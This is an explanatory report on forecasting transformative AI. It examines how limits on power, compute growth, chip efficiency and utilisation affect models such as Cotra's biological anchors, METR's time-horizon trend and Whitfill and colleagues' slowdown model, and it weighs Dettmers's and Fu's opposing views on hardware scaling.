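The best-known forecast that combines brain estimates with training costs is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a transformative AI system, using anchors such as the brain's computing speed, the computation in a human lifetime and the computation in all of evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford a run of that size:

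affordable training computation = spending on the run × operations per dollar

In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, spending on computation and the number of operations each dollar buys both grow over time, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train such a system. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

The equation has no term for power, so a power shortage can affect the forecast date only by raising the cost of computing or limiting how much a developer can spend. The price of electricity has little effect. Doubling it raises the total cost of computing by about 9%, which delays a target by less than three weeks if computing grows fivefold a year. Limited supply can matter much more, because a developer with enough money may still wait years for a grid connection. A forecaster who uses a model based on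 spending should therefore check that there will be enough electricity for the chips the money would buy.

### A model of slower computing growth

Other forecasts extend a trend in what AI systems can do instead of basing a target on the brain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

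*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) illustrates the extrapolation with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month is roughly eight doublings longer. At 218 days per doubling, models would reach it about 4.8 years after o1's release. According to the paper, such long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on constant factors. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 218 days later, whereas doublings that took 50% longer would delay it by 2.4 years.

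Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how the doubling time depends on computing. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training, and A measures how much the algorithms multiply the effect of that computation. If A doubles, a developer can reach the same horizon with half the training computation. The function F converts the multiplied, or "effective", computation into a time horizon. E is the computation used for experiments, and the second equation gives how fast those experiments improve the algorithms. The exponent β accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find, and λ accounts for diminishing returns to larger experiments.

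If experimental computation grows steadily, algorithms settle into steady growth too. Their growth rate is λ/β times that of the experiments. Assuming that training and experiments grow together, the model reduces to:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The elasticity γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1% with the algorithms unchanged. The horizon and total computation both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves that of the horizon.

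They estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, a tenfold increase in training computation alone would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold. If experiments also grew tenfold, better algorithms would raise the total gain to 7.7-fold.

The table applies this proportional rule to the power growth rates in the section on supply. It assumes that the doubling time is seven months when training computation grows 4.2-fold a year, and that experiments slow as much as training does.

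| Growth in power per year | Growth in computation per year | Horizon doubling time | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 4.2-fold | 7 months | 4.7 years |
| 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 11 months | 7.0 years |
| 1.15-fold | 1.9-fold | 16 months | 10.4 years |
| None | 1.6-fold | 21 months | 14.3 years |

The seven-month doubling time is for the whole period from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who starts from a faster recent trend should shorten every doubling time by the same proportion, provided computation grew about as fast during the recent trend as over the whole period.

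### The forecast for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 computation would keep growing at its projected 2029–2030 rate. In this scenario, computation grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

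A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend predicts. The delay is longer at 80% because agents meet the stricter standard later, so more of the progress happens during the slow period. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability, which agents reach sooner, is delayed by only two years.

These delays come from projected spending. Whitfill and colleagues did not model grids, transformers or cooling, so a power shortage would cause further delay only if it kept OpenAI from buying as much computation as it planned. If OpenAI's projection already allowed for a shortage, deducting one from the projection would count it twice.

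Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computation. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against computation on logarithmic scales should give a straight line within each family. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

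The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. That ratio probably stayed closer to constant in the models behind METR's trend. Correcting for this difference improved the fit to 95%. Most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones, so the test only weakly supports a constant γ.

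A curve in which γ falls as computation grows fits slightly better, at 97%. With that curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. This date depends more on whether the straight line continues than on any one-off loss from heat.

### Moving computation from experiments to training

A developer short of power could protect its largest training run by cutting experiments. In the version with a falling γ, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of all research computation. If a developer raised that share to half without using more power, training computation would rise fivefold and experimental computation would fall by 44%. With the elasticities above, the horizon would eventually be about 1.6 times as long as it would be without the change.

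That is less than one doubling, and a developer can make the change only once. The benefit would come sooner than the final figure suggests, because the larger training run helps immediately while the loss of experiments slows algorithmic progress gradually.

The same lag softens a general slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues say that algorithmic progress currently adjusts to a change in computation with a half-life of months, but in their equations the half-life is inversely proportional to the growth rate of experimental computation. If that growth fell from 4.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the adjustment would take about three times as long, and algorithms would meanwhile improve faster than the proportional rule predicts.

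### Better algorithms at fixed power

Algorithms can improve without any change in a site's electricity supply. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of training computation by about 3.5 each year, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 37.

Algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year nearly doubles the rate at which effective computation grows, so it nearly halves the delay from a one-off loss of hardware. If hardware alone grows 4.2-fold a year, losing two thirds of it causes a delay of nine months. With algorithms included, effective computation grows 14.7-fold a year and the same loss causes a delay of five months.

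How much algorithms help during a lasting slowdown depends on what limits research. The table shows growth in computation slowing from 4.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year under two assumptions.

| Case | Growth in effective computation per year | Time for a 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 14.7-fold | 2.6 years |
| Computation slows, algorithms don't | 5.6-fold | 4.0 years |
| Algorithms slow in the same proportion | 2.4-fold | 7.9 years |

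The same power limit causes a delay of 1.4 years if algorithmic research doesn't depend on computing, and 5.3 years if it depends entirely on computing. A forecaster who projects algorithmic progress at its past rate is assuming the smaller delay.

Research also depends on people, and a company short of power may still be able to hire. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version of the model in which researchers' labour has twice the weight of computing. If staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth rate of computation halves, growth in the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of researchers has grown much more slowly than computation, so hiring contributed little to past growth.

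*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicts that AI systems will automate much of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. Whitfill and colleagues exclude a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware, so their forecast applies only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

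The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which AI systems gradually take over coding and then other research work. Growth in computing is an input to the model. A power limit would still slow experiments, but more capable AI systems could learn more from each one. These systems also run on accelerators, so an electricity shortage would limit how many could work at once.

### Losses that a trend already contains

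Capability trends such as METR's are based on models trained on real machines, which throttled on hot days, waited for slower chips and stopped when parts failed. The trend already reflects these losses, so a forecaster who extends it and then deducts 5% for heat counts the heat loss twice.

If developers had used 35% of peak throughput in every year of the trend, their models would have been weaker than at full utilisation, but the horizon would have grown at the same rate. A forecast that extends the trend therefore already includes 35% utilisation.

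If utilisation changed during the period, the trend already includes that change, and only a further change needs a correction. For example, a steady fall from 40% to 20% over five years would have reduced the annual growth factor for computation by 13%, and the measured horizons would reflect this. If utilisation then stayed at 20%, computation would grow faster, because the annual loss would have ended.

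To convert OpenAI's past spending into computation, Whitfill and colleagues estimated which GPUs it used, what they cost and how fully it used them. A constant error in utilisation changes the level of their computing trend but not its slope, and their forecast uses only the slope.

Past trends already include most of the loss from heat, but they mostly leave out power shortages that haven't happened yet. Llama 3 needed 27 megawatts, and the first sites for such runs could often use existing grid capacity. A run that needs several gigawatts may have to wait for new power plants, and data from smaller runs don't show how long that wait would be.

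### Dettmers's case that hardware rules out AGI

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a much stronger claim about physical limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that hardware is about to stop improving and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will therefore never arrive. He knows one of the main sources of recent hardware gains well, because his earlier research helped large models run on numbers stored in fewer bits.

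His argument has four steps:

1. Computing means moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but data still has to travel across the chip, so memory takes up more and more of the area and limits the useful speed.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as specialised matrix units, faster memory and shorter number formats. Improvements to whole racks will also run out by 2026 or 2027.
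3. Each equal step in capability needs exponentially more resources. Better GPUs used to supply most of that increase at roughly constant cost. Without them, costs rise exponentially, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.
4. A superintelligent machine could not escape these limits by improving itself, because chips and the transformer (the standard design for language models) are already close to their physical optimum.

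The slow rise in 16-bit efficiency from the H100 to Rubin supports part of the second step.

But performance per dollar didn't stop rising in 2018. At the prices given earlier, a V100 offered about 10 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2020 and an H100 about 33 billion in 2023. Both figures are for 16-bit numbers, and both chips have matrix units and high-bandwidth memory, so none of these can explain the threefold gain. Meta also expected GB200s to deliver 1.7 to 1.9 times as much training throughput as H100s with the same power.

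The physical limit is also further away than Dettmers suggests. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, conventional chips could perform about 150 times more operations per joule. Their calculation counts short wires beside the transistors, so his point about memory is a good reason to expect a smaller gain in practice, though it doesn't show that the gain will be zero.

If chips stopped becoming more efficient, computation would still grow as long as the power supply kept expanding, but more slowly. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold rise in throughput would take if training runs stay the same length.

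| Growth in power per year | Efficiency grows 42% a year | Efficiency stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 5.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.6-fold | 8.4 years | 14.7 years |
| 1.15-fold | 14.1 years | 49 years |

The halt in GPU progress that Dettmers predicts would delay the rise by only two years if power for the largest sites keeps growing quickly, but by 35 years if that power grows 15% a year. His conclusion therefore depends on electricity and money as much as on chips. He doesn't estimate how much of either is available, or how much computation AGI would need, so his argument supports slower growth but can't show that computing will stop growing before it reaches the amount AGI needs.

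His comparison with biology has the same gap. He says human brains can't grow larger because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for two bigger ones, and that digital computing is approaching similar limits. But a data centre's owner can buy more electricity.

Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work, and argues that training data for robots is too expensive to collect. This cost may delay human-level robots whatever happens to power and chips, but a forecast of software ability shouldn't include it.

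### Fu's reply about unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) at the cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that better use of existing chips could bring the next tenfold gain in performance. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of peak throughput, and text generation often uses less than 10%. Fu also expects gains from 4-bit training, and points out that models at the time reflected older hardware, because developers had yet to train on clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

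The training of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth supports the 20% figure. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta as saying it trained the model on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOP/s each, using 8-bit numbers. He identifies the GPUs as H100s, which peak at about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, and puts utilisation at 20%. He estimates that the run used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 46 days at the speed Meta reported.

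The same figures show why unused capacity can be hard to recover. Llama 3 was trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs at 41% of their 16-bit peak, or about 406 trillion FLOP/s each. Behemoth used a format with twice the peak speed and delivered slightly less per GPU. It was also a mixture-of-experts model trained on twice as many GPUs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number format. But much of the apparent drop in utilisation came from the higher peak rather than slower computation, and a forecaster can't assume that doubling the peak again will double throughput.

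NVIDIA claims that its 4-bit training recipe can match the accuracy of 8-bit and 16-bit training while processing far more text on the same hardware. The recipe has to keep training stable despite the narrow range of 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells chips that support the format. Matching accuracy also doesn't show how much of the format's higher peak speed a large cluster would deliver.

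Raising utilisation would need little new power infrastructure, which strengthens Fu's case at a site with a fixed power supply. At Meta's site, for example, useful work could replace the dummy calculations that fill pauses in training, without raising peak demand.

By the delay formula, doubling utilisation from 20% to 40% would bring a target forward by five months at fivefold growth. The best sustained rates for large matrix multiplications are 65% to 90% of peak, so even perfect software could raise utilisation from 20% by a factor of only 3.3 to 4.5, which would bring the target forward by nine to eleven months. A tenfold gain would bring it forward by 17 months, but would also require number formats with fewer bits or new chips. Each of these gains happens only once, so they can postpone the effect of a growth limit but can't remove it.

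Fu's point about newer hardware had its first large test in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems, the family that includes the GB200. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that another 400,000 GPUs were coming. He had an interest in saying so, as NVIDIA had invested $30 billion in OpenAI and expected to sell the additional chips. Developers were still scaling up nine months after Dettmers predicted that scaling had one or two years left, though that period hadn't ended.

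The release can't show how much of the model's ability came from the hardware, because OpenAI could have improved its algorithms at the same time. To separate the two effects, a forecaster would need to know how much computation the run used.

Fu and Dettmers disagree less about existing AI systems than the titles of their essays suggest. They debated the essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's description, Fu said that AI agents could already help with work as difficult as writing GPU kernels, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. If agents write better kernels, they can recover some of the unused capacity, and a site could then deliver more computation from the same electricity.
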